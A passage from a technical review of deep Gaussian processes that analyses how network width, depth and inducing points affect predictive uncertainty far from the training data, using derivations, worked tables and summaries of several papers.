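$$\mathrm{var}(f_*) = (1-c) + \frac{c}{1+cA}, \qquad A = \mathbf 1^\top(\tilde K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf 1$$

The last term is the remaining uncertainty about the constant. Before any data arrive, $A=0$ and the variance is 1. As the data pin the constant down, $A$ grows and the variance falls toward $1-c$. With $l=1$ and noiseless observations many lengthscales from each other:

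| Training observations | Variance at a far input |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| unlimited | 0.63 |

These numbers are calculated from the convergence theorem; Pleiss and Cunningham did not measure them. The fall in far variance depends on the spread of the data as well as the number of observations. A thousand observations within a small fraction of a lengthscale give about as much information about the constant as a single observation does, and leave the far variance near 0.86.

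The mean far from the data changes too. With one observation $y_1$, the prediction at a far input is $0.37\,y_1$, and with many observations it is the model's estimate of the constant. That is often a more sensible guess than the 0 a single GP predicts, though here it results from stacking, not from a choice the user made.

If the hidden layer's signal variance is $s_1^2$ instead of 1, then $c = \exp(-s_1^2/l^2)$, so only the ratio of the second layer's lengthscale to $s_1$ matters:

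| $l/s_1$ | Prior correlation at infinite distance | Lowest possible far variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The variance of 0.11 is a fraction of the second layer's signal variance, which training can raise, so it need not be small in absolute terms. The absolute variance far from the data is at least the prior variance of the part of the function that varies with the input. That seems reasonable if the function varies there about as much as it does near the data.

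In the infinitely wide model, the variance rises away from the data over about the same distance as a single GP's. With one noiseless observation and $l=1$, it is 0.54 at one first-layer lengthscale away, 0.82 at two and 0.86 at three, which is practically its final value. When the kernel settings are fixed, the variance still does not depend on the observed values. These results assume zero mean functions. With an identity mean in a hidden layer of fixed width, the covariance does go to zero with distance. Adding a layer applies the same formula again, with $k$ in place of $k_1$.

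### What the data can no longer change

At finite width, a deep GP's posterior averages over many configurations of the hidden values. Each configuration fixes a kernel matrix, and the configurations that explain the observations well get the most weight. Pleiss and Cunningham describe the posterior as a mixture of basis functions that adapt to the data, and show that this mixture depends less on the data as the width grows.

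The reason is that a wide hidden layer offers almost no choice of kernels. Take two training inputs on either side of a jump, one first-layer lengthscale apart, with $l=1$. The limiting kernel gives them a covariance of 0.67. To fit the jump without also making the function jagged elsewhere, the hidden layer needs to push that covariance down to, say, 0.1 or less. The prior probability that it does so is:

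| Width | Probability of a covariance below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.002% |
| 10 | about 7 in a billion |

Observations can overcome poor prior odds, but the odds get worse with every added dimension, while the amount of evidence in a given dataset stays fixed.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, express this in terms of each layer's Gram matrix, which holds the average product of the hidden values for every pair of training inputs. The log prior of the Gram matrices grows in proportion to the width, while the log likelihood of the observations stays the same size. At infinite width, the posterior therefore puts all its weight on the Gram matrices that the prior alone would give, whatever the labels are. *Why bigger is not always better* had already raised this objection to infinitely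 wide Bayesian neural networks, whose kernel depends only on settings chosen in advance.

Yang and colleagues propose a different limit, in which the number of outputs grows along with the hidden layers. Since real data have a fixed number of outputs, this means copying the labels $N$ times, where $N$ is the factor by which the layers have widened. The influence of the likelihood then grows at the same rate as that of the prior. They compared the theory with a deep GP that had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, on 50 data points about yachts. Training changed the model's Gram matrices greatly, and the trained matrices closely matched the predicted ones. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) extends the method to images, and Yang and colleagues cite its accuracies as 92% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets.

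An infinitely wide model therefore does not need a fixed kernel, but copying the labels to avoid one reduces its uncertainty. The hidden layers behave as though the data had been observed many times. In the limit, each layer's Gram matrix has a single value, so the model no longer averages over alternative Gram matrices.

Learning also has little effect on the covariance between a training input and a far input. With one hidden layer of unit prior variance, this covariance is $\exp(-(1+g)/2l^2)$, where $g$ is the mean square of the training input's hidden values. At the prior value $g=1$, it equals $\exp(-1/l^2)$, as before. Training can freely reshape covariances between training inputs, but it affects the covariance with a far input only through $g$. This too is a calculation, not a result Yang and colleagues report.

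### Fat tails and prediction intervals

The variance fully describes a prediction only if the prediction is Gaussian. Pleiss and Cunningham's tail theorems show that depth makes a deep GP less Gaussian and width makes it more so. The non-Gaussian shape comes from mixing zero-mean Gaussians with different variances, which puts more probability near the centre and at the extremes than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance would.

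With squared exponential layers, the output at any one input has the same variance whatever the hidden values are. Kozdoba and Mannor (2026) point out in *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* that this output is therefore exactly Gaussian at every depth before training. Only the joint distribution over several inputs is non-Gaussian, so the fat tails appear in quantities such as the difference between two outputs or the slope of the function.

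The slope gives a simple formula. In a deep GP with $L$ layers and one input dimension, the slope is a product of random matrices, one per layer. Its kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, is

$$3\left(1+\frac{2}{H}\right)^{L-1}$$

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and larger values mean fatter tails.

| Width | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
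| 10 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.06 | 3.12 |

Kurtosis grows multiplicatively with depth, but greater width brings it back toward the Gaussian value of 3. At width 100, even extreme depth has little visible effect at most lengthscales. Kozdoba and Mannor drew samples from 1,000 layers of this width. When the lengthscale was 90% of the critical value above which the functions collapse to constants, the samples looked like Gaussian noise. Visible structure appeared only within about 1% of the critical value. At width 10, they saw it between 91% and 97% of the critical value.

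The slope of a two-layer model of width 1 is a product of two independent Gaussians, so treating it as Gaussian gives prediction intervals that are too narrow at high confidence levels. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean misses the slope 6.5% of the time, close to the 5% for a Gaussian. At three standard deviations the miss rate is 2.0% instead of 0.27%, and at four it is 0.65% instead of 0.006%, about a hundred times higher. For a 99.9% interval from a narrow deep GP, sampled predictions are therefore a better basis than the variance.

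A prior with fat tails does not guarantee fat tails at a far input after training. For example, if the second layer has learned $\sin(h)$ and has negligible variance of its own, every prediction lies between $-1$ and $1$, but a Gaussian 95% interval computed from the far variance of 0.43 runs from about $-1.3$ to $1.3$.

### Experiments on width

Experiments with ordinary neural networks cannot easily isolate the effect of width, because a wider network can also represent more functions. Pleiss and Cunningham avoid this problem by using deep GPs, which have infinitely many basis functions in each layer even at width 1. Extra width therefore adds no capacity, and any change in performance has another cause. Besides fitting a step function, they tested regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data. Performance peaked at width 1 or 2 and then declined as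 the model approached its limiting GP.

They predicted that ordinary networks would show the same decline once they had enough capacity. They tested this on networks with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that acts like a Gaussian prior. Depending on the dataset, the networks needed as many as 500 to 1,000 hidden units to have enough capacity, and adding more made performance worse.

Lee and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. They compared 180 networks with five hidden layers, 125 tanh and 55 ReLU, that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The widest consistently generalised best, and the infinitely wide limit did better still. With 45,000 training images, the corresponding GP with a ReLU kernel classified 55.7% of the test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best finite ReLU network. With 50,000 training images of handwritten digits (MNIST), the figures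 were 98.75% and 98.64%.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In Lee and colleagues' networks, width also adds capacity, a confound that Pleiss and Cunningham set out to remove. Their networks also differed in how they limited the weights. The widest network was not always the best in Lee and colleagues' results either. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, their best tanh network had 500 units per layer, though they tried far wider ones. For deep GPs, where capacity is not an issue, the evidence for narrow layers seems stronger, though it comes from one group and fairly small datasets.

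None of Pleiss and Cunningham's experiments measured uncertainty far from the training data. They measured likelihood, error and accuracy on test points from the same datasets as the training points. Likelihood rewards error bars of the right size, but only at the test points. A model of width 1 could therefore score best on all three and still be the worst at recognising an input far from the training data.

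Lee and colleagues examined the variance of the infinitely wide model. When they sorted test images by predicted squared error and averaged over groups of 100, the predicted and actual errors were highly correlated. This is encouraging evidence that the variance can rank ordinary test images by error, but those images came from the same source as the training set.

In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) tested how width affects Bayesian neural networks outside the training range. They fitted networks with one hidden layer of 20, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units to 370 noisy points from the curve $\sin(10x)\,x^2$, then tested them on 130 points beyond the ends of the training range. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior, the predictions became more overconfident as the width grew, and outside the training range the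 intervals almost never contained the true values. At width 200 with ReLU units, neither this sampler nor a factorised variational approximation showed the expected rise in uncertainty. At the largest widths, the variational method with ReLU units did best overall.

This is weak evidence about width itself. As a Bayesian network widens, its exact posterior approaches that of a GP, whose intervals should not miss nearly everything. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the sampler failed to explore the whole posterior. Their prior for the noise level may also have contributed. It was a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.001, far below the noise of 0.25 in the data, and a prior that favors almost no noise tends to make a model overconfident about its curve.

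## What depth does to uncertainty

Extra layers change a deep GP's uncertainty in one of two ways, depending on the lengthscales. With long lengthscales, functions drawn from the prior become flatter with each layer, so a few observations fix the prediction even far from the data. With short lengthscales, the model stays uncertain far from the data but becomes almost as uncertain close to it. Exact formulas for very wide models show both effects, and in 2026 Kozdoba and Mannor found the lengthscale that separates the two at any width.

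### Adding layers to a very wide model

An infinitely wide deep GP is a single GP, as Pleiss and Cunningham showed, and each new layer changes its kernel by the same formula. Suppose every layer has a zero mean function and unit signal variance. Let $c_n$ be the correlation between the function values at two inputs after $n$ layers, and let $l$ be the lengthscale of the later layers, with squared distances divided by the width as before. Then

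$$c_{n+1} = \exp\left(-\frac{1-c_n}{l^2}\right)$$

Two infinitely distant inputs have a correlation of 0 after one layer. With $l=1$, the correlation is 0.37 after two layers, then 0.53, 0.63 and 0.69. As with two layers, training data can remove at most this shared part of the variance, so the lowest possible variance far from the data is $1-c_n$:

| Layers | $l^2=0.5$ | $l^2=1$ | $l^2=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
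| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| infinitely many | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A correlation of 1 is always a fixed point of the recursion. When the correlation $c_n$ is close to 1, each layer multiplies the gap $1-c_n$ by about $1/l^2$. If $l$ is greater than 1, the gap shrinks geometrically and the functions soon become constant. At $l=1$, the case that Duvenaud and colleagues examined for infinitely deep kernels, the gap still goes to zero but only as $2/n$, so it is still about 0.02 after a hundred layers.

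If $l$ is less than 1, two nearby inputs become less correlated with each layer and two distant ones become more correlated, until both pairs approach the same correlation. With $l^2=0.5$, that correlation is 0.20, and two inputs 0.14 first-layer lengthscales apart have a correlation of 0.99 after one layer, 0.86 after five and 0.27 after ten. In the limit of infinite depth, the model is a random constant plus independent noise at every input, so an observation is no more informative about nearby inputs than about distant ones.

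Infinitely wide neural networks behave in much the same way. Kozdoba and Mannor cite earlier work showing that in tanh networks, as depth grows, the correlation between two inputs tends either to 1 or to a smaller fixed value, depending on the variances of the weights and biases. With ReLU units, it tends to 1 for every choice of those variances.

The recursion also shows how the variance rises with distance. These are the variances of five-layer models after a single noiseless observation, next to those of a single GP:

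| Distance, in first-layer lengthscales | Single GP | Five layers, $l^2=0.5$ | Five layers, $l^2=1$ | Five layers, $l^2=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| very far | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

With $l^2=0.5$, the variance is already near its maximum half a lengthscale from the observation, so it is useful for ranking inputs by distance only very close to the data. With $l^2=2$, the variance rises with distance but never exceeds 0.08. With $l^2=1$, it rises much like the single GP's variance, but to about half the height.

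The height of the rise matters less than its shape, because training can increase the height by raising the last layer's signal variance. In the five-layer model with $l=1$, a signal variance of 3.2 would give the non-constant part of the function a variance of 1. But rescaling does not change the shape, so it cannot restore the ranking by distance that the model with $l^2=0.5$ has lost.

### Narrow layers: flat stretches and rare jumps

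At finite width the correlations are random, and the effect of depth is easiest to see in the slope of the function. In a deep GP of width 1 whose layers all have unit signal variance and lengthscale $r$, this slope is a product of independent Gaussians, one per layer, each with standard deviation $1/r$.

The average size of one layer's slope is $0.80/r$, so, as Duvenaud and colleagues point out, a lengthscale of $r=0.80$ keeps the average size of the overall slope the same at every depth. But the geometric mean of the size of one layer's slope is only $0.53/r$, so at $r=0.80$ the typical overall slope falls by a third with each layer. After ten layers it is 0.017, while a few very steep places keep the average at 1.

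The logarithm of the slope is a sum of independent terms, one per layer, so the slope approaches a log-normal distribution as depth grows. By that approximation, about two thirds of the slopes after ten layers lie between 0.0005 and 0.56. The functions that Duvenaud and colleagues drew from the prior are nearly flat over long stretches, and their values cluster around a few levels.

For an input far from the data, the clustering is the bigger problem. Once one layer gives two inputs the same value, no later layer can separate them, so each added layer is another chance for a far input to merge permanently with a training input. *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* gives a related result, that later layers can remove discontinuities in the first layer's function but cannot add new ones.

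Deep GPs with wider layers tend to lose information by responding mainly to one input direction. The slope becomes a matrix that describes how much the hidden values change for a small move in each input direction. Duvenaud and colleagues simulated deep GPs with five input dimensions and five outputs per layer, and by six layers one direction usually dominated the other four. When they passed a two-dimensional cloud of points through successive random layers, the points concentrated along thin filaments.

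An input can then move far from the training data in most directions while hardly moving in hidden space. A PCA mean function also discards directions, but here the random layers determine which ones. In the same simulations, no direction came to dominate for hundreds of layers when the width was above 100, so the problem mainly concerns narrow models.

### When every function becomes constant

The slope describes only what happens between neighbouring inputs. To follow two inputs at any distance, let $D_n$ be the squared distance between their hidden vectors after $n$ layers of width $H$. Given $D_n$, each coordinate of the difference between their hidden vectors at the next layer is Gaussian with variance $2(1-e^{-D_n/2r^2})$, so the expected value of $D_{n+1}$ is $2H(1-e^{-D_n/2r^2})$. Because $1-e^{-x}$ is never more than $x$, this is at most $D_n H/r^2$.

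*How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* uses this bound to prove that if $r>\sqrt H$, all pairs of inputs converge to the same hidden value with probability 1, so the prior in the limit contains only constant functions. With a fixed lengthscale, wider layers make this collapse less likely. That advantage disappears if the kernel divides squared distances by the width, because the condition then becomes $l>1$, the same as in the infinitely wide model.

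Tong and Choi (2020), in *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems*, derived a more accurate bound $u_n$ on the expected squared distance:

$$u_{n+1} = 2H\left(1-\left(1+\frac{u_n}{Hr^2}\right)^{-H/2}\right)$$

As $H$ grows with $l=r/\sqrt H$ held fixed, this becomes the recursion for the infinitely wide model. In a comparison with 2,000 simulated draws from a ten-layer deep GP, it stayed close to the simulated average, while the older bound grew exponentially. The condition for collapse was still $r>\sqrt H$.

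Tong and Choi also derived recurrences for other kernels. The rational quadratic kernel, a mixture of squared exponentials with different lengthscales, collapses under much the same condition. The cosine kernel collapses at width 1 when its period is too long. They conclude that the spectral mixture kernel, which multiplies a squared exponential by a cosine, never collapses, but this seems too strong. For small distances, their recurrence at width 1 multiplies the squared distance by $4\pi^2(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$ per layer, where $\sigma$ is the kernel's bandwidth and $\mu$ its frequency. When that factor is below 1, distances that start small shrink to zero.

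### The exact threshold

The theorems based on average distances leave a gap, because the average can grow while almost every individual distance shrinks. Kozdoba and Mannor closed it by following the random distance itself. Their recursion, for layers with zero mean and unit signal variance, is

$$D_{n+1} = 2\left(1-e^{-D_n/2r^2}\right)X_n, \qquad X_n \sim \chi^2_H$$

where $X_n$ is the sum of the squares of $H$ independent standard Gaussians, drawn afresh for each layer. When $D_n$ is small, this is approximately $D_{n+1} \approx D_n X_n/r^2$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

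$$\log D_{n+1} - \log D_n \approx \log X_n - 2\log r$$

So the logarithm of a small distance performs a random walk. The average of $\log X_n$ is $\psi(H/2)+\log 2$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. If the average step is negative, the walk drifts to minus infinity and the distance goes to zero. The average step is zero when $r$ equals

$$r_c(H) = \sqrt2\, e^{\psi(H/2)/2}$$

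| Width | Threshold $r_c$ | Older condition, $\sqrt H$ | Threshold in terms of $l=r/\sqrt H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 9.95 | 10 | 0.995 |

The two conditions differ most for narrow layers. At width 1 and $r=0.8$, each layer multiplies a small squared distance by 1.56 on average, but the geometric mean of the multiplier is only 0.44. The prior therefore collapses to constant functions with probability 1, even though the older bounds do not shrink. It also collapses at the lengthscale that keeps the average slope constant. Tong and Choi reported that their simulated functions of width 1 began to escape collapse once $r$ fell below 1, but by the newer theorem they should still collapse, more slowly, until $r$ is below 0.53.

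For $r$ above the threshold, the proof again uses the inequality $1-e^{-x} \le x$, which makes the random walk an upper bound on the logarithm of the distance from any starting point. By the law of large numbers, the walk goes to minus infinity, so the distance goes to zero. Below the threshold, small distances tend to grow, and large ones cannot persist because $D_{n+1}$ is at most $2X_n$ however large $D_n$ was. Kozdoba and Mannor prove that the distance then converges to a single limiting distribution, however close or far apart the two inputs start. The hidden values of any finite set of distinct inputs also converge to a unique joint distribution.

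Simulations of the recursion at widths of 1, 10 and 100 followed 300 pairs that started at a distance of 1. At 1.1, 1.5 and 2.5 times the threshold, the mean logarithm of the squared distance fell at the predicted rate, which reduces the typical squared distance per layer by 17% at 1.1 times the threshold and by 84% at 2.5 times. Below the threshold at width 100, the mean levelled off within a few hundred layers except at 0.999 times the threshold, the closest case, where it was still changing after 2,000 layers.

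The limiting joint distribution is not Gaussian. If it were, the squared distance between two inputs would be a fixed multiple of a chi-squared variable. One more layer would multiply a new chi-squared variable by a factor that depends on the old distance and is therefore random. The result cannot have the original distribution, which contradicts the assumption that the limit is stable. Samples close to the threshold showed clusters, strings and loops that differed from one draw to the next.

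Below the threshold, the amount of variation that remains depends on how close the lengthscale is to the threshold. Kozdoba and Mannor compare the typical squared distance in the limit with that between two independent hidden vectors. The limiting squared distance is at most 98% as large when the lengthscale is half the threshold, 35% at 0.9 times the threshold and 4% at 0.99 times. These bounds are the same at every width and equal the values of $1-c$ that the recursion for the infinitely wide model gives for $l=0.5$, 0.9 and 0.99.

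### What this implies for predictions

Kozdoba and Mannor study the prior and do not examine predictions far from the data, so the consequences for predictive variance are inferences from their theorems.

Above the threshold, an infinitely deep model contains only constant functions, so one noiseless observation reduces the variance to zero at every input. In a narrow model, much of the variance disappears after a few layers. With width 1, $r=1$ and one noiseless observation, the variance far from the observation, averaged over the observation's possible values, is 0.67 with two layers and about 0.40 with three. In the infinitely wide model with $l=1$, it is 0.86 with two layers and 0.72 with three.

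In a narrow model the variance also depends on the observed value, unlike in a single GP with fixed kernel settings. With two layers, width 1 and $r=1$, the variance is 0.55 if the observation is 0 and 1.01 if it is 2. The correlation between the far input's value and the observed one is uncertain, and this uncertainty affects the variance more when the observed value is large. It disappears as depth increases, because the correlation tends to 1.

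Below the threshold, the far variance stays positive but no longer depends on distance. In the limit of infinite depth, swapping any two inputs leaves the distribution unchanged, so the prediction given any training set is the same at every new input. If the training outputs rise smoothly from $-1$ to $1$, an infinitely deep model would make the same prediction just beside the lowest training point, just beside the highest and a thousand lengthscales away. The prediction would depend only on the training outputs, as if they were a random sample from some unknown distribution.

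So an infinitely deep model doesn't give useful uncertainty about inputs far from the training data on either side of the threshold. Above it, the variance does not rise away from the data, while below it, the variance rises immediately next to each training point and then stays flat. The error bar in the second case may be a reasonable size, since it reflects the spread of the observed outputs, but it would be just as wide where the model has plenty of data.

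### Models with two to six layers

These conclusions require infinite depth, but practical deep GPs usually have two to five layers. At that depth, much information about distance can remain. In the infinitely wide model with $l^2=0.5$, after five layers the correlation is still 0.86 for two inputs 0.14 lengthscales apart, compared with 0.20 for two distant inputs. Kozdoba and Mannor leave open how fast the hidden values converge in general, so the theorems do not give a depth at which the information is lost.

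The theorems also assume zero mean functions, the same lengthscale in every layer and no connections from the input to later layers. Tong and Choi found no collapse with input connections or with mean functions that vary with the input. They analyze non-constant means only briefly, but their result for the identity mean agrees with the fact that such a layer carries the distance between two inputs forward. A constant mean function does not prevent collapse, since it cancels when one hidden value is subtracted from another. The sharp threshold applies to the squared exponential kernel, and whether other kernels have one is an open question.

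Training changes the lengthscales and gives more weight to functions that fit the data. If two observations differ by more than the noise can explain, no constant function fits both. Above the threshold, the posterior of a finite-depth model must then put its weight on the rare functions that are not flat, and its variance far from the data need not be small. The theorems about the prior do not determine how large that variance will be.

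In practice, training does not always find those functions. Tong and Choi trained zero-mean deep GPs with two, three and four layers of width 30 on the MNIST digits. Without constraints on the kernel settings, accuracy was about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. They attribute this to the output being flat. They then kept each layer's squared lengthscale below a fixed fraction of the width times the signal variance, which rules out the region where $r>\sqrt H$. The best accuracy with this constraint was 91.21%. Salimbeni and Deisenroth had reported 98.06% with non-zero mean functions.

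Tong and Choi found that the unconstrained models easily entered the collapse region and could not leave it. This is good evidence that collapse can happen in shallow models during ordinary training, though the failure could be partly due to the difficulty of optimisation. A collapsed model gives every image nearly the same class probabilities, so its uncertainty cannot distinguish a digit from an unrelated picture. On two small regression datasets, with two to six layers and two to nine units per layer, the unconstrained models also learned poorly at greater depth. Their errors tended to be worse when the distances between hidden values dropped sharply at the last layer, and the constraint reduced both problems.

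Deep GPs that avoid collapse often gain little from extra layers. *Deep learning with differential Gaussian process flows* (2018) lists results for deep GPs with two to five layers and 100 inducing points on eight datasets. The error fell from 4.00 to 3.72 on one dataset and from 3.79 to 3.68 on another, and barely changed on the other six.

*How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* offers a possible explanation, although it studies a different kind of deep GP. In that model, each layer sets the local lengthscale of the next layer instead of providing its input. The distribution of the layers' values converges at a geometric rate to a limit that does not depend on the first layer, so layers beyond a certain depth add almost nothing. Having few layers also helps with uncertainty far from the data, because a far input has fewer chances to be mapped to nearly the same values as the training inputs.

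## How inducing points change the variance in hidden layers

The calculations for width and depth treated every layer as an exact GP. Practical deep GPs replace the training set in each layer with a small set of inducing points, which splits the variance at an input into two parts. The non-parametric part depends only on where the input lies relative to the inducing points, and the parametric part comes from uncertainty about the function's values at those points. Popescu and colleagues found that the non-parametric variance in hidden layers shrinks to nearly zero as inducing points are added, and they interpret this as lost uncertainty. However, the same shrinkage happens in a single GP whose total variance is exactly right.

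### Sparse variational GPs

An exact GP with $n$ training inputs needs on the order of $n^3$ operations, too many for a large dataset. A sparse GP instead uses $M \ll n$ inducing points at locations $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_M)$, and $u$ denotes the function's values there.

Michalis Titsias introduced the variational version in 2009, which gives $u$ a Gaussian approximate posterior $q(u)$ with mean $m$ and covariance $S$. James Hensman and colleagues later made $m$ and $S$ explicit parameters so that training can use small batches of data, as *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes. Popescu and colleagues stress that inducing points leave the model unchanged, because averaging over $u$ gives back the original GP. The choice of $M$ and $Z$ therefore affects only the quality of the approximation.

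If $u$ were known, it would act as a set of noiseless observations, and the single-GP formulas would apply. Averaging those formulas over $q(u)$ gives a mean $\mu(x) = k_x^\top K_{uu}^{-1} m$ and a variance $a(x) + b(x)$, with

$$a(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K_{uu}^{-1} k_x, \qquad b(x) = k_x^\top K_{uu}^{-1} S K_{uu}^{-1} k_x$$

Here $K_{uu}$ contains the covariances between the inducing points, and $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and each inducing point. The non-parametric variance $a(x)$ is the variance that would remain if $u$ were known exactly. In matrix form, it is $K_{ff} - Q_{ff}$. The parametric variance $b(x)$ depends on $S$.

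Training maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \mathcal{N}\big(y_i \mid \mu(x_i), \sigma_n^2\big) - \frac{a(x_i)+b(x_i)}{2\sigma_n^2}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big]$$

The final term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q(u)$ is from the prior $p(u)$. The objective rewards a good fit and penalises variance at the training inputs, and the penalty on $a(x_i)$ draws the inducing points toward the data. According to *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025), learning $Z$ together with the kernel settings takes on the order of $nM^2$ operations per step. With 10,000 training inputs and 100 inducing points, that is about 100 million operations, compared with about a trillion for the exact GP.

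### Far from the inducing points in a single GP

As $x$ moves far from every inducing point, $k_x$ and the parametric variance go to zero, and the non-parametric variance rises to the prior variance, $k(x,x)$. A single sparse GP therefore behaves like an exact one far from the data, as long as the inducing points stay near the data. *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (Sáez-Maldonado, Maroñas and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) also shows that the total variance never exceeds the prior variance with the best choice of $S$. A badly chosen starting value of $S$ can push the total variance above the prior variance.

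The variance depends on the distance to the inducing points, so it can be high even at a training input. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the nearest inducing point to a lone training input is half a lengthscale away. The total variance at that training input is 0.23, while an exact GP would give 0.01. Van der Lende and colleagues warn that a GP with too few inducing points may behave as if underfitted.

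Adding inducing points changes how the total variance is split between its parametric and non-parametric parts. For example, suppose a single GP has unit prior variance, all its data near the origin, and a test input ten lengthscales away. With one inducing point, at the origin, the variance at the test input is entirely non-parametric. We can then add a second inducing point at various distances from the test input. The data don't constrain the function's value at this second point, so the best $S$ leaves the variance of that value at 1.

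| Distance from the test input to the second inducing point, in lengthscales | Non-parametric variance | Parametric variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The non-parametric variance falls from 1 to 0 while the model's total variance does not change. The split between parametric and non-parametric variance changes in the same way near the data. If every training input has its own inducing point and $m$ and $S$ are optimal, the sparse GP is identical to the exact GP, and its non-parametric variance is zero at every training input. A low non-parametric variance is therefore not evidence of overconfidence, which can only be judged from the total variance.

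### The toy experiment

Each layer of a deep GP has its own inducing points, and those of the second layer lie in hidden space. The usual method also assumes that the layers' approximate posteriors are independent.

Popescu and colleagues trained a model whose layers have zero mean functions on a toy regression problem with inputs between $-5$ and $5$. For an input at $-7.5$, the non-parametric variance is high in the first layer and close to zero by the last. It falls because training places the second layer's inducing points between $-2.5$ and $2.5$, the same interval as the training inputs' hidden values.

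The effect appeared with only two hidden layers, grew stronger as inducing points were added, and occurred across the whole range of inputs, including the training inputs. Popescu and colleagues conclude that every layer after the first then relies on its parametric variance alone, and that the deep GP is not distance-aware.

A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. Let the second layer have unit lengthscale and prior variance, with its inducing points evenly spaced from $-2.5$ to $2.5$. A far input has a hidden value drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and the hidden values of the training inputs are spread evenly over the interval. The average non-parametric variance in the second layer is then:

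| Inducing points | Far inputs | Training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The non-parametric variance falls by more than a factor of ten between three and five inducing points. Throughout this range it is the same for far inputs as for training inputs, so the drop removes no information about distance from the training data. With three points, the variance of 0.3 is mostly approximation error, because the second layer has too few inducing points to determine its function anywhere, and adding points removes that error.

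In the single GP, the parametric variance made up for the fall in the non-parametric variance. In the hidden layer it mostly does not, because the training inputs have hidden values all around the inducing points, so the data determine $u$ closely. An exact second layer with the same hidden values would be just as confident. The information about distance is lost when the first layer maps the far input among the hidden values of the training inputs, however many inducing points the second layer has.

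The remaining variance comes from how the learned function varies over a far input's possible hidden values. In the toy experiment, this variation kept the total variance higher for far inputs even though the non-parametric variance had collapsed.

The collapse matters to anyone who uses the non-parametric variance alone to detect outliers, as Popescu and colleagues do. In their image experiments, a model with three hidden layers got worse at detecting two of three unfamiliar datasets when the number of inducing points increased from 50 to 100.

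### When the hidden values form two clusters

With two inducing points, the table gives far inputs the higher non-parametric variance, because the points lie at the ends of the interval and the far inputs' hidden values concentrate in the middle. The binary classifier whose first layer leaves a gap around zero between the two classes is a case like this. Suppose the second layer has inducing points at $-c$ and $c$, lengthscale $l$ and prior variance $s_2^2$. Exactly halfway between them, the non-parametric variance is

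$$a(0) = s_2^2\left(1 - \frac{2e^{-c^2/l^2}}{1+e^{-2c^2/l^2}}\right) = s_2^2\left(1-\operatorname{sech}\frac{c^2}{l^2}\right)$$

This variance is high only if the lengthscale $l$ is short compared with $c$. It is 96% of the prior variance at $l = c/2$, 35% at $l = c$ and 3% at $l = 2c$.

The hidden value of a far input is not exactly zero but a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0, s_1^2)$. Proposition 3.2 of Popescu and colleagues states that this randomness cannot reduce the non-parametric variance below its value at the midpoint if $l^2 \ge 2c^2$. A recalculation gives a different answer. The average over the draws is

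$$\mathbb{E}_h[a(h)] = s_2^2\left(1-\frac{2\left[e^{-c^2/(l^2+2s_1^2)} - e^{-3c^2/l^2}\right]}{\left(1-e^{-4c^2/l^2}\right)\sqrt{1+2s_1^2/l^2}}\right)$$

The derivative in their proof omits the contribution of $e^{-3c^2/l^2}$. With that term included, the slope of the average at $s_1^2 = 0$ is a negative multiple of

$$\frac{c^2}{l^2} - \frac12 + \frac12 e^{-2c^2/l^2}$$

This expression is zero when $c = 0$ and increases with $c$, so it is positive for any two separate inducing points. A little randomness in $h$ therefore lowers the non-parametric variance at every lengthscale. This happens because the midpoint is a local peak of this variance, and any small move away from it brings $h$ closer to one of the inducing points.

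The condition $l^2 \ge 2c^2$ also favours long lengthscales, where the variance at the midpoint is already low (11% of the prior variance at $l^2 = 2c^2$). Popescu and colleagues suggest $c = 3s_1$ as a realistic separation, which gives the following values for a second layer with unit prior variance. The last column assumes that the second layer has learned the values $-1$ and $1$ at the two inducing points.

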